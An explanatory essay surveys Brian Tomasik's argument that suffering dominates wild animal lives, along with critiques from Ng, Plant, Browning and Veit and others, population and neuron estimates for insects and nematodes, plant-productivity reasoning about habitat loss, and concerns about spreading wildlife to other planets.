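# Brian Tomasik's case for a technological future that reduces wild animal suffering

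## Why Tomasik thinks suffering outweighs happiness in the wild

Brian Tomasik is an American essayist known for arguing that life in the wild holds more suffering than happiness. He graduated in computer science from Swarthmore College in 2009 and then worked as a software engineer at Microsoft for four years, according to his personal site. In July 2009, he published *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* under the name Alan Dawrst. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a think tank he helped to start, now hosts the essay. The journal *Relations. Beyond Anthropocentrism* printed a revised version under his own name, in which Tomasik (2015) wrote that suffering "plausibly dominates happiness in nature". He uses the term wild animal suffering for the suffering of animals living outside human control, from causes such as hunger, disease, parasites, weather and predators.

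Tomasik came to the subject as an environmentalist who had been president of his high school's environmental club for three years. In *How I Started Writing about Wild-Animal Suffering*, he says his views changed in 2005, when essays by the philosopher Peter Singer convinced him that animals matter ethically. That October he wrote to Singer to ask whether a utilitarian would have to support destroying rainforest if insect lives were bad on balance. In a paper on diet, Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan calculated how many years of animal life a change of habitat prevents, and a footnote cited the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who had argued in 1995 that suffering predominates in nature. David Pearce's *The Hedonistic Imperative*, which Tomasik came across in 2006, may have finally persuaded him. The philosopher Oscar Horta contacted him in 2008 and introduced the idea to colleagues in Spain and Latin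 America.

Tomasik's ethics are suffering-focused, meaning he prioritizes preventing suffering over creating happiness. When he moved his essays from a site with "utilitarian" in its address to one called Essays on Reducing Suffering, he explained in *History of this website* that he disagrees with conventional utilitarianism in many ways.

Tomasik's case has four steps. First, most wild animals live net negative lives, which contain more suffering than happiness. Second, small animals, especially insects, make up most of the total because there are so many of them, even after a discount for the chance that they feel nothing. Third, it would be better if fewer of them came into existence. Fourth, the future matters most because people with far greater powers could spread wildlife to other planets or into simulations, so the first priority is to make sure that those people care about the suffering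 this could cause. He does not ask for faster technology, and he thinks waiting may be wiser in artificial intelligence. For anyone who counts happiness as fully as suffering, the later steps depend heavily on the first.

### Deaths against days

Tomasik's argument starts from how animals reproduce. In a stable population, each parent has on average one offspring that survives to replace it, however many it produces. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs and a scallop about 2 million. Biologists call species r-selected when their females produce very many offspring and nearly all of them die young. Zebras and humans are closer to the K-selected end of the scale, with few young and a lot of care for each.

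Tomasik also points to how wild animals die. A zebra takes five or six minutes to suffocate in a lioness's jaws, and a bird with salmonella may shiver and waste away for up to three days. He gives an evolutionary reason to expect dying to be especially painful. An animal that can still breed needs to function, so natural selection limits how crippling its ordinary distress can be. Once death is inevitable, selection no longer keeps the animal's suffering bearable.

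Tomasik says he would give up several years of life to avoid the average death in the wild. If that trade is right, the death of an animal that lives only a year or two outweighs the happiness in its life, even if its days are good. Tomasik doubts that they are, given cold, hunger and fear. He allows that animals that live longer than about three years may be exceptions. They wouldn't change his broader conclusion, because he thinks almost all the feeling in nature belongs to small animals, whose adults live for weeks or months and whose young mostly die within days.

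Tomasik gives several reasons why animals might not kill themselves even if their lives are as bad as he thinks. Most animals probably do not understand death, much as a person in a nightmare feels terror without realizing that waking would end it. They have no painless method, and if most of their suffering comes from dying, an early death would prevent little of it. Animals also discount the future, and natural selection has given them a will to live that is partly separate from how they feel. He points out that hens in battery cages do not kill themselves either, and few people conclude that those hens are content. These reasons answer the objection that animals with such bad lives would kill themselves, but they do not show that the lives are bad, because the absence of suicide is not evidence of either happiness or misery.

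An invented example shows how bad death must be for suffering to outweigh happiness. Suppose 10,000 young hatch, of which 9,998 live 3 days and 2 live 730 days, and every day of life is mildly good. Together they live 31,454 days, or about 3.1 days per animal. Their lives are net negative as a whole if one death is bad enough to outweigh about 3.1 good days, which is a low bar. If dying takes an hour, that hour has to be about 75 times as bad as an ordinary hour is good.

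If 9,900 of the hatchlings die before they can feel anything, neither their deaths nor the days they lived count in the sum.

| When feeling begins | Deaths felt | Days felt | Good days that a death must outweigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| At hatching | 10,000 | 31,454 | 3.1 |
| After 9,900 have died | 100 | 1,754 | 17.5 |
| After all 9,998 early deaths | 2 | 1,460 | 730 |

For suffering to outweigh happiness in the same brood, with the same deaths, a death must be bad enough to more than cancel out anywhere from half a week to two years of good life. The quantity behind this range affects the answer more than any other in the example, and biologists know little about it.

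Tomasik's evidence on when young animals begin to feel comes mainly from a European Food Safety Authority report on animals in experiments. According to the report, most vertebrates are at risk of poor welfare from the last third of development inside the egg or mother, while fish, amphibians, cephalopods and decapods are at risk once the young can feed independently. Tomasik notes that striped bass start to hunt small crustaceans a few days after hatching, and that a female produces nearly half a million eggs. He also cites skink embryos that hatch within seconds and sprint away when something disturbs the nest. Such behaviour makes early feeling plausible for the young that survive to that stage. But the report's thresholds were meant for legal protection and were deliberately cautious. Many of the young are also already dead by about the time they would start to feed, so a fish that dies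 on its second day may fall on either side of the threshold.

Tomasik also concedes that a given injury may hurt short-lived animals less, because they have less to lose from it in evolutionary terms. If so, a human's horror at being eaten is a poor guide to how many good days the pain of a hatchling's death outweighs.

### Ng's theorem and its error

For years the argument seemed to have mathematical support. In *Towards Welfare Biology*, Ng (1995) proposed a science of how well animals' lives go and offered a theorem about the balance of enjoyment and suffering. In his model, an animal that breeds successfully enjoys an amount E, an animal that fails suffers an amount S, and there are n failures for every success. Both feelings motivate behaviour, and both use some of the body's resources. Natural selection favours the widest gap between the reward for success and the penalty for failure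 that those limited resources allow.

Ng made two assumptions about the resources needed to produce feeling. Enjoyment and suffering require equal resources (the functions are symmetrical), and each further unit of resources yields less feeling than the one before (they are concave). Since failures are n times as common as successes, a given level of suffering per failure uses n times the resources of the same level of enjoyment per success. The best split is therefore where the last unit spent on suffering yields n times as much feeling as the last unit spent on enjoyment, or S′ = nE′. Because returns diminish, each failure suffers less than each success enjoys. Ng thought this reduction was too small to offset the number of failures, so total suffering, nS, would still exceed E. He called this result the Buddhist premise.

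That final inference was wrong, as Ng himself agreed when he revisited it with the economist Zach Groff. In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom*, Groff and Ng (2019) found that the corrected model leaves the balance open. Ng had relied on a geometric figure, but a simple counterexample shows the mistake. If feeling grows as the three-quarters power of cost, which is a concave function, then at the best split E equals n³ times S. With ten failures per success, the one winner enjoys a thousand times what each loser suffers, so total enjoyment is a hundred times total suffering. If the power is one-quarter instead, total suffering is more than four times total enjoyment. The totals are equal when feeling grows as the square root of cost. Groff and Ng's corrected general condition is that suffering exceeds enjoyment if the *square* of the function is concave. Habituation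 and diminishing returns give some reason to think the function itself is concave, but nobody has evidence about its square.

Groff and Ng also tried a logarithmic function, because people perceive differences in length and other stimuli on roughly that scale. With this function, a large budget shifts the balance towards suffering and a small one shifts it towards enjoyment. If the budget reflects how intensely an animal can feel, as they suggest with some hesitation, then the most intensely sentient animals are the most likely to suffer on balance. This is a problem for Tomasik's argument, which relies on fish fry and insects, because those animals may feel less intensely than others.

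Tomasik had cited the theorem as support, and he later added a note about the correction, saying that he had not looked into it in depth. His comparison of deaths with days does not use the theorem, but the wider literature relied on it more. In *How much do wild animals suffer*, a plain-language account of the correction, Freitas-Groff (2019) observed that many works on wild animals cite Ng's result, often along with several other sources that all go back to it. The apparent agreement among independent authors therefore came from a single source. Freitas-Groff also made clear that the new paper does not show that enjoyment predominates.

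The model is weak evidence in either form because it assigns all the enjoyment to animals that breed and all the suffering to those that don't, although an animal that never breeds may have eaten well for a month. Tomasik's argument still has to account for the trade-off that the more often the young of a species fail to breed, the less natural selection favors making each failure painful.

### Whether anyone can make the comparison

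The best-known attack on this view is *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering* by Michael Plant, a philosopher in the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and argument to look for the ways to do the most good. Plant argues that nobody can know whether wild lives are good.

Plant complains partly that Tomasik is selective, dwelling on the zebra's death while passing over the years of grass, sex and company before it, and leaving out the lions' pleasure. He calculates that if a zebra lives 25 years and takes 6 minutes to die, each of those minutes would have to be 2,190,000 times as bad as its average minute was good for the death to outweigh the life. In his reply on the website Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik corrects the lifespan to about nine years, which still leaves a factor of nearly 800,000, and grants that most people would probably judge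 a full-length zebra life worth living. Plant seems to be right about zebras, unless one shares Tomasik's values. For the invented brood of hatchlings, though, a six-minute death needs a factor of only about 750, so Plant's arithmetic is strongest for long-lived animals like zebras, on which Tomasik's argument depends least.

Plant anticipated this argument and called it a bait and switch, because it takes its horrific examples from animals like zebras but its numbers from animals like fruit flies. He suggests that animals with many offspring can run "on autopilot" and so probably have less capacity to feel. Tomasik accepts this as a general trend but thinks there are so many of these animals that their numbers outweigh it.

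The deeper objection is that there is no way to measure whether a zebra's pains outweigh its pleasures. Two friends who disagree about which of two oddly shaped containers holds more water can weigh them, and so learn to guess better. No such check is available for the zebra, even to people who know all the biology. Tomasik asks whether one would rather not exist than be an insect, but this doesn't help, because the answer reflects how a human feels about an insect's life.

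Tomasik does not believe there is a fact of the matter about how intense an experience is, or how pleasure compares with pain. He compares asking whether a life holds more suffering than happiness to asking whether Alice is a better employee than Barbara, because the answer depends on which measures one picks, and that is a moral choice. "Personally, I'm close to a strong negative utilitarian," he writes, so it is very clear to him that nature contains more suffering than happiness, though other people's values imply the reverse. He thinks it plausible that more than half of well-informed people would agree with him, but calls this pretty unclear.

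Plant answered that this undermines the original essay, because if nothing makes it true that one quantity is larger, it makes no sense to say there is more suffering than happiness. He accused Tomasik of retreating from a bold factual claim to a moral one when challenged. In the comments, Plant proposed starting from self-reports of how good or bad people feel. Tomasik asked what score to give someone who would not accept one second of torture in exchange for any amount of happiness, since a score of minus infinity would outweigh all the others in any total and any finite minimum would be arbitrary.

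Plant is right about the wording of the 2009 essay. A reader would take it to describe the world and would not guess how much its verdict depends on Tomasik's values. But Plant's scepticism would also rule out a judgement he accepts, that factory-farmed chickens live in net misery, because that judgement also weighs pains against pleasures across species. It is believable because the chickens' suffering so exceeds their pleasure that almost any exchange rate between the two gives the same answer. The same may be true of some wild animals. A hatchling that can feel and starves on its third day is a plausible example, but a zebra is not. So the comparison is possible in extreme cases, and the dispute is about how many wild animals have such lives.

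### The case for good lives

Heather Browning and Walter Veit, two philosophers of animal welfare, think the number is smaller than Tomasik supposes. In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023), they argue that it is at least as plausible that pleasure dominates as that suffering does.

One argument against this view is that predators usually kill fast, because live prey may escape, and that shock may dull the pain. In one experiment, rats that had been exposed to a cat became less sensitive to painful stimuli, and a drug that blocks opioids reversed the effect. The explorer David Livingstone remembered being in a lion's jaws as "dreamy". In his essay, Tomasik accepted that endorphins might reduce the pain, but he pointed to a filmed warthog that screamed for about two and a half minutes, and remarked that the same reasoning would excuse brutal slaughter on farms. The rat experiment shows that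 this kind of pain relief exists, but how often it works in a real kill is unknown, and it does little for an animal that starves.

Their stronger point is that everyday life brings pleasures as well as hardships. Feelings guide behaviour in pairs. Hunger drives an animal to look for food, and taste and fullness reward it for eating, so a list of hardships that omits the matching comforts is incomplete. They add play, mating, exploration and birdsong, which seems to involve the bird's own opioids, and suggest that simply being alive may feel mildly good. They also question the claim that prey live in constant fear. Elk and other prey behave differently near predators, but they can be cautious without feeling dread, and chronic stress damages the body, so selection should tend to limit it. These arguments are reasonable, but nearly all of them concern animals that live long enough to have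 such experiences.

Browning and Veit argue that the young of r-selected species may start to feel late or feel only weakly. Where early death is mostly a matter of luck, a hatchling gains little from a capacity to suffer that takes resources to maintain. They then rework Horta's calculation for the Atlantic cod. They assume that a tenth of 2 million eggs hatch, that each hatchling counts for a tenth of an adult, and that each suffers for 10 seconds. That makes 200,000 seconds of suffering, or about 2.3 days, against two survivors that live 16 years each. Even if the suffering is as bad as possible (100 out of 100) and the survivors' lives are barely positive (0.1 out of 100), they find that pleasure outweighs suffering by more than eight to one.

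Their figures in fact give about five times as much happiness as suffering, but this depends on the assumption that each hatchling suffers for 10 seconds. At one minute each, suffering outweighs happiness. If the survivors' happiness is 1 out of 100 instead of 0.1, the two balance at a little over eight minutes. Browning and Veit say elsewhere in the paper that starvation can take days or weeks, though they expect slow deaths to be less intense. Their cod example does show that suffering need not outweigh happiness even when most lives are bad, because a few long lives can contain most of the experience, but it gives no reason to expect that they usually do.

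### What to measure

Browning and Veit insist that without data both camps are trading intuitions, and the research charity Wild Animal Initiative also treats whether wild lives are good or bad overall as an open question in *Core Concepts*. Ecologists can collect some of the missing data without a theory of feeling, by recording the day on which the young of a species die, what kills them, and how long they take to die. Comparing those records with the age at which the senses and brain begin to work together would show which row of the hatchling table the species resembles.

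Measuring the feelings is harder. Researchers often treat stress hormones and similar markers as signs of welfare, but Wild Animal Initiative warns that they need to validate each marker first. To do this, they would start with conditions whose effect on an animal's feelings they can reasonably predict, then check the marker against them. This procedure is still largely theoretical. For the evolutionary model, Groff and Ng would want to know how much of a burden suffering and enjoyment place on the body, but no one has settled whether the relevant burden is neurotransmitters, energy or distraction.

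Choice experiments come closest to measuring how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering, since they can show what an animal will put up with to get something it wants. But most of them show only the order of an animal's preferences, not their strength, so the results can't be added up over a lifetime. Tomasik expects a difficulty even with perfect data. One animal might refuse any life that ends with a predator killing it, while another might accept that death for the good years before it. If a habitat produces both animals, someone has to decide whose standard to use in judging it.

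## Insects, plant growth and habitat loss

Nearly all the animals in a habitat are tiny. In *How many wild animals are there*, a running tally on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives 100 to 400 billion birds, at most about a trillion mammals, and 10^13 to 10^15 fish or more. His range is 10^17 to 10^19 for land arthropods, which include insects, mites and spiders, and 10^20 to 10^22 for nematodes, tiny roundworms that live in soil and on the seabed.

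The figure of 10^18 insects that Tomasik uses in his calculations seems to come from soil samples from southeast England. In 1960 the entomologist C. B. Williams reported that researchers at the Rothamsted station had found 20 million insects per acre in the top few inches of soil and then, as their technique improved, 200 to 400 million, or five to ten per square centimetre. That density over the earth's whole land surface would give about 8 × 10^18 insects, which Williams lowered to a working figure of 10^18 because so much land is cold. Tomasik thinks the samples probably included mites and springtails, small wingless relatives of insects.

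Recent counts are higher. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, combined thousands of measurements from around 500 sites and estimated that soils contain about 10^19 arthropods, give or take a factor of two. About 95% of them are mites and springtails. Van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther, in *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios*, estimate that surface soils contain 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes, or roughly 44 for every soil arthropod. So most land animals are nematodes, which are worms with a few hundred neurons, and the typical "insect" in Tomasik's calculations is more like a mite than a bee.

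### How much a small mind counts

Nobody knows whether such animals feel anything. Tomasik handles this uncertainty with expected value, weighting an animal's suffering by the chance that it is sentient. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares the welfare of different species, put that chance at 6.8% for the nematode *C. elegans*. People who build on its work use about 30% for mites and springtails and 50% or more for ants. At 30%, the mites and springtails count as almost 3 × 10^18 sentient animals, and at 6.8% the soil nematodes count as 3 × 10^19. Wild birds and mammals together number perhaps 10^12. If all sentient animals count equally, the chance for mites and springtails would have to be about one in ten million for their total to be as low as that of wild birds and mammals.

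The percentages are uncertain, though. The nematode *C. elegans* has nerve cells that respond to harm, trades one motivation off against another, and learns by association. *The conscious nematode*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a method for assessing sentience under which high confidence in even three such markers counts as "substantial evidence". The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine argued instead that if we start by assuming the worm is not conscious, its success on these tests shows that the tests are inadequate. More experiments of the same kind won't settle this, because the disagreement is about what the experiments measure.

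The chances for individual animals are also correlated. A 6.8% chance that nematodes suffer is closer to a 93% chance that none of them does and a small chance that nearly all of them do than to 6.8% of them suffering. Someone who follows expected value would act on that small chance because there are so many nematodes. Someone who distrusts acting on small chances, even when the stakes are enormous, can accept every figure above and still leave nematodes out, though it is much harder to leave out ants, at 50%, for that reason.

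Even a sentient mite may feel less than a mouse. Tomasik prefers to weight each animal by the square root of its brain size, a compromise between counting every animal equally and counting only the total amount of brain tissue. An animal with a brain one-millionth the size of another's would then count for a thousandth as much.

Large animals do not lead by neuron count either. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* (2017) estimates that earth has 10^23 to 10^24 neurons, spread fairly evenly among small land arthropods, fish and nematodes, though nematodes may have far more than the other two groups. All human brains together contain fewer than 10^21. EA Forum's *Soil invertebrates* estimates that soil ants, termites, springtails, mites and nematodes each have many more neurons in total than wild vertebrates and farmed animals, which is hard to reconcile with the blog's figure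 for fish.

Weighting animals by body mass changes the comparison most. Rosenberg and colleagues put the dry mass of all land arthropods at about 300 million tonnes, similar to the mass of humanity and its livestock. By this measure, land arthropods are about as important as people and farm animals, whereas by number they are hundreds of millions of times as important. Tomasik thinks weighting by body mass undervalues insects.

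### Plant growth as the measure

No one could look after this many animals individually, so Tomasik focuses on food, which he says limits how many are born. Nearly all of that food starts as plants. Net primary productivity (NPP) is the plant matter an area produces in a year, minus what the plants use themselves. On the website Reducing Suffering, he argues that animals, fungi and microbes eventually eat almost all of this plant matter, apart from what burns or gets buried, because otherwise dead vegetation would keep piling up.

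Tomasik reasons that if animals get a roughly constant share of plant matter, their total metabolism rises and falls with net primary productivity (NPP). Most vertebrates spend 2 to 8% of their resting energy on the brain and spinal cord, so total brain activity should rise and fall with NPP too. If sentience is proportional to brain activity, and one ignores differences in how good or bad lives are, total suffering is roughly proportional to NPP. He concludes that lower NPP means fewer births and less suffering.

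Ecologists warn that food webs are so complex that nobody can foresee how helping one species will affect the others. Tomasik agrees, and says this is a reason to work on plant growth. If someone gives a million dollars to 2,000 people in an isolated economy, it is very hard to predict who will end up with how much, but the economy still contains a million dollars. Lowering NPP is like handing out less money, whereas vaccinating wild mammals is like trying to control who ends up with it.

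A textbook table that Tomasik reproduces lists how much plant matter different land types produce each year, known as net primary productivity (NPP). Tropical rainforest produces about 2,200 tons per square kilometre, temperate deciduous forest 1,200, boreal forest 800, farmland 650, temperate grassland 600 and desert 90. Replacing forest with crops should therefore lower NPP substantially, while ploughing up grassland may leave it unchanged or raise it slightly.

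The weak step is the assumption that animals consume a constant share of NPP. Tomasik cites figures showing that plant-eaters consume about 13% of NPP on land and 35% in water, and a table showing that grassland animals weigh more per acre than forest animals. Nematode counts are stronger evidence against the assumption. Van den Hoogen and colleagues found that 38% of soil nematodes live in sub-Arctic regions and only 21% in the tropics, although rainforest is nearly three times as productive as boreal forest. Worms in cold soil presumably use energy more slowly, so NPP might still be a fair guide to total metabolism. But it is a poor guide to the number of worms, and Tomasik's argument requires an estimate of how many animals die because it relies heavily on the badness of dying.

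### The quarrel with Ng over conservation

In a 1995 paper, Ng wrote that misery predominates in nature and that reducing the number of miserable individuals would, other things being equal, raise overall welfare. In 2016, he argued that concern for animals strengthens the case for conservation. Even if animal welfare is given a weight of only 1%, he wrote, it makes environmentally unfriendly growth very doubtful. Tomasik (2016) cited Ng's earlier work in his reply, *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*. If most wild lives are net negative, a preserved forest keeps producing them. Tomasik submitted the reply to *Animal Sentience*, which had published Ng's 2016 article, but it did not appear there.

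Tomasik acknowledges that burning a rainforest or paving a field usually causes severe suffering at the time, but he claims that the suffering prevented by decades of smaller animal populations outweighs it. He also thinks there is a strong possibility that meat production, especially beef, prevents more suffering among wild animals than it causes on farms, because grazing takes up about a quarter of the world's ice-free land. He has not campaigned for destroying habitats.

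Tomasik later regretted the title, because by "habitat" he had meant primary productivity, or the part of it that feeds sentient animals. Destroying a native habitat can increase plant growth, as when ranchers irrigate a desert for cattle or fertilizer runs into a clear, nutrient-poor lake. In such cases he thinks preserving the habitat probably reduces suffering. Climate change may turn some land to desert and make some deserts greener, and fishing can increase the number of animals one step down the food chain. Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013), in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, found that turning forest and grassland into cropland lowers net primary production in the vast majority of places, but that irrigation and heavy fertilizer use have pushed it above its natural level in regions such as the Nile delta and the Netherlands. So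 his rule holds more often than not for farmland, but anyone applying it has to check the particular field.

### Fourteen million insect-years

In *Humanity's Net Impact on Wild-Animal Suffering*, also from 2016, Tomasik estimates how many insect-years the average person prevents. He starts from a review of invertebrate studies that found an average decline of 45% over forty years, but he distrusts that figure and assumes a decline of only 10%. A tenth of 10^18 insects is 10^17, and each insect missing for a year counts as one insect-year, so people prevent 10^17 insect-years each year. Divided among 7 × 10^9 people, that is about 14 million insect-years per person per year.

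He then compares the 10^17 insects with farmed animals. He gives a chicken 10,000 times the weight of an insect for its neurons, and assumes that a year on a farm is five times as bad as a year in the wild. The world's 20 billion farmed birds then suffer as much as 10^15 insects, and cattle, pigs and other large livestock add about 2.3 × 10^15. The insects' total is still about thirty times larger. If animals are weighted by body mass instead, cattle alone count as 7 × 10^16 insects, which is close to the insvects' total even if a typical insect weighs 3 milligrams, far more than most mites and springtails. With Rosenberg and colleagues' total, a 10% loss of arthropods is about a tenth of the combined mass of humans and livestock, more than half of which is livestock. Someone who weights animals by mass should therefore conclude that farming adds several times as much suffering as the missing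 insects would have had.

Tomasik also questions whether the measured declines show that there are fewer wild animals. The Living Planet Index, published by the conservation charity WWF, tracks a fixed set of vertebrate populations and averages their percentage changes. If elephant numbers fall by 80% and mouse numbers stay the same, the average decline is 40%, but the total number of animals hardly changes because mice far outnumber elephants. A fixed set can also miss the species that move in as others decline. For insects, he looked at a German nature reserve where the catch in monitoring traps fell by 78% in 24 years. Those traps catch mainly flying insects, and he found no comparable data on mites and springtails, which are more numerous.

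The evidence on plant growth is the hardest to reconcile with his estimate. Krausmann and colleagues calculated how much of the land's potential NPP people take by harvesting, by burning and by making land less productive. The share rose from 13% in 1910 to 25% in 2005. But potential NPP also rose, from 52 to 59 billion tonnes of carbon a year, mainly because plants in their model grow faster with more carbon dioxide in the air. Subtracting people's share leaves about 45 billion tonnes for wildlife in 1910 and 44 billion in 2005. The human population grew fourfold in that time, but the food left for wild animals was "almost unchanged between 1910 and 2005", as Tomasik wrote on Reducing Suffering. It rose slightly after about 1970, while the animal indices halved.

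Tomasik calculates that, without the extra growth from carbon dioxide, people would have lowered plant growth on land by about 8%, or roughly 1% per billion people, which fits his assumed 10% fairly well. With that extra growth, the land produced 55 billion tonnes in 2005, more than the 52 billion he uses for a world without people. People emit the carbon dioxide, so a total of their effects has to include it. Some of the harvest also goes back to wild animals as crop roots, dung and waste, so the amount that feeds them is between 44 and 55 billion tonnes, a range that includes the 52 billion. Tomasik concludes that humanity has either slightly decreased or slightly increased the food available to small animals, and that the difference may be noise. The study also covers only land, which accounts for about half of the world's NPP. The sign of the fourteen million figure is therefore in doubt,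 and raising the count to 10^19 arthropods makes the figure ten times larger without settling its sign.

### Fewer animals, more deaths

Another drawback of insect-years is that they measure how many insects are alive but not how many die. A meadow might hold 1,000 insects that live 50 days on average, so that 20 hatch and 20 die each day. If plant growth halves and lifespans stay the same, 500 insects remain and 10 die each day. If a farmer instead sprays insecticide while the plants grow as before, the surviving insects have more food each and breed faster, but the poison kills many of their young early. If the population again settles at 500 but the average lifespan falls to 10 days, 50 insects die each day, more than twice as many as before the spraying.

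In a stable population, daily deaths equal the number of animals divided by their average lifespan in days. Killing therefore raises the number of deaths whenever it shortens lives by a larger factor than it shrinks the population. Whether a pesticide does this depends on how fast the species can breed and how long the poison lasts. Some insecticides stay in the soil for months or years and get into plants, making the food unusable, which is closer to lowering NPP. But doses too small to kill can leave insects disoriented and bad at finding food. If pesticides caused part of the decline in Germany, deaths may have risen even as catches shrank. Tomasik believes that dying is a large part of what is bad in a short life, and on that view one has to know why insect numbers fell before calling the fall good.

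### Grilo's soil animals

Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied this kind of arithmetic to food in *More animal farming increases animal welfare if soil animals have negative lives?* (2025). He compared the effects of different foods on farmed animals with their effects on ants, termites, springtails, mites and nematodes in the soil. He estimated that a kilogram of beef requires so much land that it prevents 1.39 billion animal-years of life in the soil, 164 billion times the animal-years it adds for cattle. Assuming that soil animals' lives are a quarter as bad as their best possible lives would be good, he recommended eating more beef.

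To compare species, he divides an animal's neuron count by a human's and raises the result to a power, the exponent. At an exponent of 0 every animal counts as much as a human, at 1 animals count in proportion to their neurons, and at 2 small animals almost vanish. Applied to the 4.4 × 10^20 soil nematodes, with 302 neurons each and no discount for doubtful sentience, his formula gives these totals:

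| Exponent | Weight of one nematode (human = 1) | All soil nematodes, in humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.4 × 10^20 |
| 0.5 | 6 × 10^-5 | 2.6 × 10^16 |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^-9 | 1.5 × 10^12 |
| 2 | 1.2 × 10^-17 | about 5,400 |

Depending on the exponent applied to neuron counts, the world's soil nematodes together matter anywhere from far more than humanity to about as much as a small town. They matter as much as humanity at an exponent of about 1.27. Grilo's best guess in 2025 was 0.5, which resembles Tomasik's square root, but he has since moved to 1. An exponent of 0.19 best fits the estimates in a book on comparing species by the philosopher Bob Fischer, who led Rethink Priorities' work on the subject. Grilo also quotes a report from that project, by Adam Shriver, which found no straightforward evidence that neuron counts reliably predict how much an animal can feel.

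Other estimates vary widely for the same reason. GiveWell recommends charities that save human lives cheaply, and saving lives affects soil animals because more people need more farmland. By 2026, Grilo had calculated that the effect of GiveWell's top charities on the welfare of soil animals ranges from a hundred-thousandth of the benefit to people to 10.9 billion times that benefit, depending on the exponent. His preferred exponent puts the effect at 41.5 times the benefit to people.

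The direction of the effect is also uncertain. He had no separate nematode count for each type of land, so he multiplied the arthropod count by 48.9 for every type. Nematodes determine the result at any exponent up to about 1.2, and he now says he does not know whether farmland has more or fewer of them than the land it replaces. He also puts the chance that nematodes have negative lives at only about 59%, and if their lives are good, his advice on beef reverses.

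Grilo sensibly came to recommend research on soil animals over changes in land use, as he explained in a comment under *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*. He repeated this recommendation in *Prioritise soil animals over farmed invertebrates?*, even though he estimated there, using his own model, that a fund that expands farmland is 3,430 times as cost-effective as humane slaughter for farmed shrimp.

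### Waiting until people can help

Ng instead favors patience, and in 1995 he urged "extreme caution" before anyone disturbs the biosphere. In a 2015 interview he opposed destruction because he believed that people will eventually be able to reduce animals' suffering and use biotechnology to make them happier. An extinct species cannot benefit from such advances. If there is a fair chance that wild animals' lives are already good, or that later generations could make them good, preserving the animals keeps those good lives possible.

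Tomasik doubts that anyone could drastically improve the lives of most wild animals, especially insects and small sea creatures, without "god-like technology". He adds that an artificial superintelligence able to manage the biosphere would probably make biological life a small part of all happiness and suffering. He also replies on moral grounds that many people think it is bad to create a miserable life but not bad to fail to create a happy one. On that view, the bad lives that habitat loss prevents now matter more than speculative happiness later. This moral reply does not apply to Ng, who counts happiness and suffering equally. The practical reply still does, because no one has a method for helping mites, and each year of waiting adds another generation or more of short-lived animals.

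The philosopher Kyle Johannsen takes a middle position, holding that people ought to intervene to help wild animals, but only where they have good reason to expect that they won't make things worse. Fischer objects that Johannsen's premises seem to favour destroying habitats. If most wild animals have lives not worth living, and people should prevent such lives when they can, then they can already do so by clearing land, while gentler methods are mostly still ideas. Johannsen could reply that animals have a right not to be killed, and that clearing a forest burns and starves those already in it. That would rule out clearing the forest, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to replant one, or to object when one slowly dries out and fewer animals are born each year. To provide such a reason, Johannsen needs either Ng's hope about the future or some doubt about how bad wild lives are.

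Ecological uncertainty is another reason for doubt, despite Tomasik's argument that NPP avoids it. When people clear or hunt out the large animals in an area, smaller competitors can take over and the total number of animals can rise. Deforested land may become irrigated pasture a decade later. Even someone who shares all of Tomasik's values therefore has reason to distrust a general policy of habitat loss, especially because extinction is permanent.

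Many people also value species and wild places for their own sake. Tomasik sets this aside because he thinks the number of sentient animals matters much more than the number of species. Someone who does value species has to weigh a definite loss against a possible reduction in suffering, and on present evidence suffering might increase instead.

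## Whether space settlement and advanced AI would multiply wild animals

On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argues that animal advocates' first priority should be to oppose future projects that would spread wildlife into space or into computer simulations. He does not want them to campaign for habitat loss, even though he thinks it usually reduces suffering, partly because most people love nature. A movement known for wanting less nature could put people off caring about wild animals, perhaps permanently, much as violent activists turned the public against the campaign to end animal experiments.

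He also worries that losing topsoil may make future wars worse, even though it probably lowers plant growth in the long run and so, on his view, prevents suffering. Wars and arms races make it harder for countries to compromise, and he thinks that even a slight loss of cooperation could add vast numbers of suffering beings in the far future. Nobody can measure this effect, but it gives someone who shares his values a reason not to welcome soil erosion.

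Spreading wildlife is easier to oppose than preserving it, because people want to keep the nature that exists but feel no duty to create more. Some deep ecologists would rather leave other planets as they are. Tomasik also borrows an argument from theology. Believers have long had to explain why a good God would create a world in which innocent animals suffer so much, and anyone who stocked a new planet with animals would face the same question.

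Tomasik concedes that these scenarios sound like science fiction to most people, that it may seem too early to do anything, and that research and outreach are vaguer than giving up meat. On timing, he answers that advocates can make the argument widely known before the technology arrives. That helps only if the values they spread last long enough, and he thinks concern for the suffering of animal-like creatures will probably be a distant memory within 5,000 years. If so, outreach now matters mainly for projects that start fairly soon, or for early decisions that later generations cannot undo.

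### Terraforming

Terraforming means changing a planet's atmosphere and surface so that life from Earth can live there. In *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, Tomasik (2014) treats Mars as a fairly realistic case. Settlers would start with microbes that tolerate extreme conditions, then perhaps introduce plants and eventually animals. He cites a 2011 review by Martyn Fogg, who thought animal life on Mars was distant but not impossible. Fogg pointed out that the early stages would be useful anyway, since a thicker atmosphere would block cosmic rays and make pressure suits less necessary.

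A planet with only microbes and plants would contain no suffering, as far as anyone knows. Terraforming would do harm only if settlers also introduced sentient animals and those animals had bad lives. The animals could be small. Settlers who want fertile soil may well bring springtails, mites and nematodes with it, which dominate Tomasik's totals.

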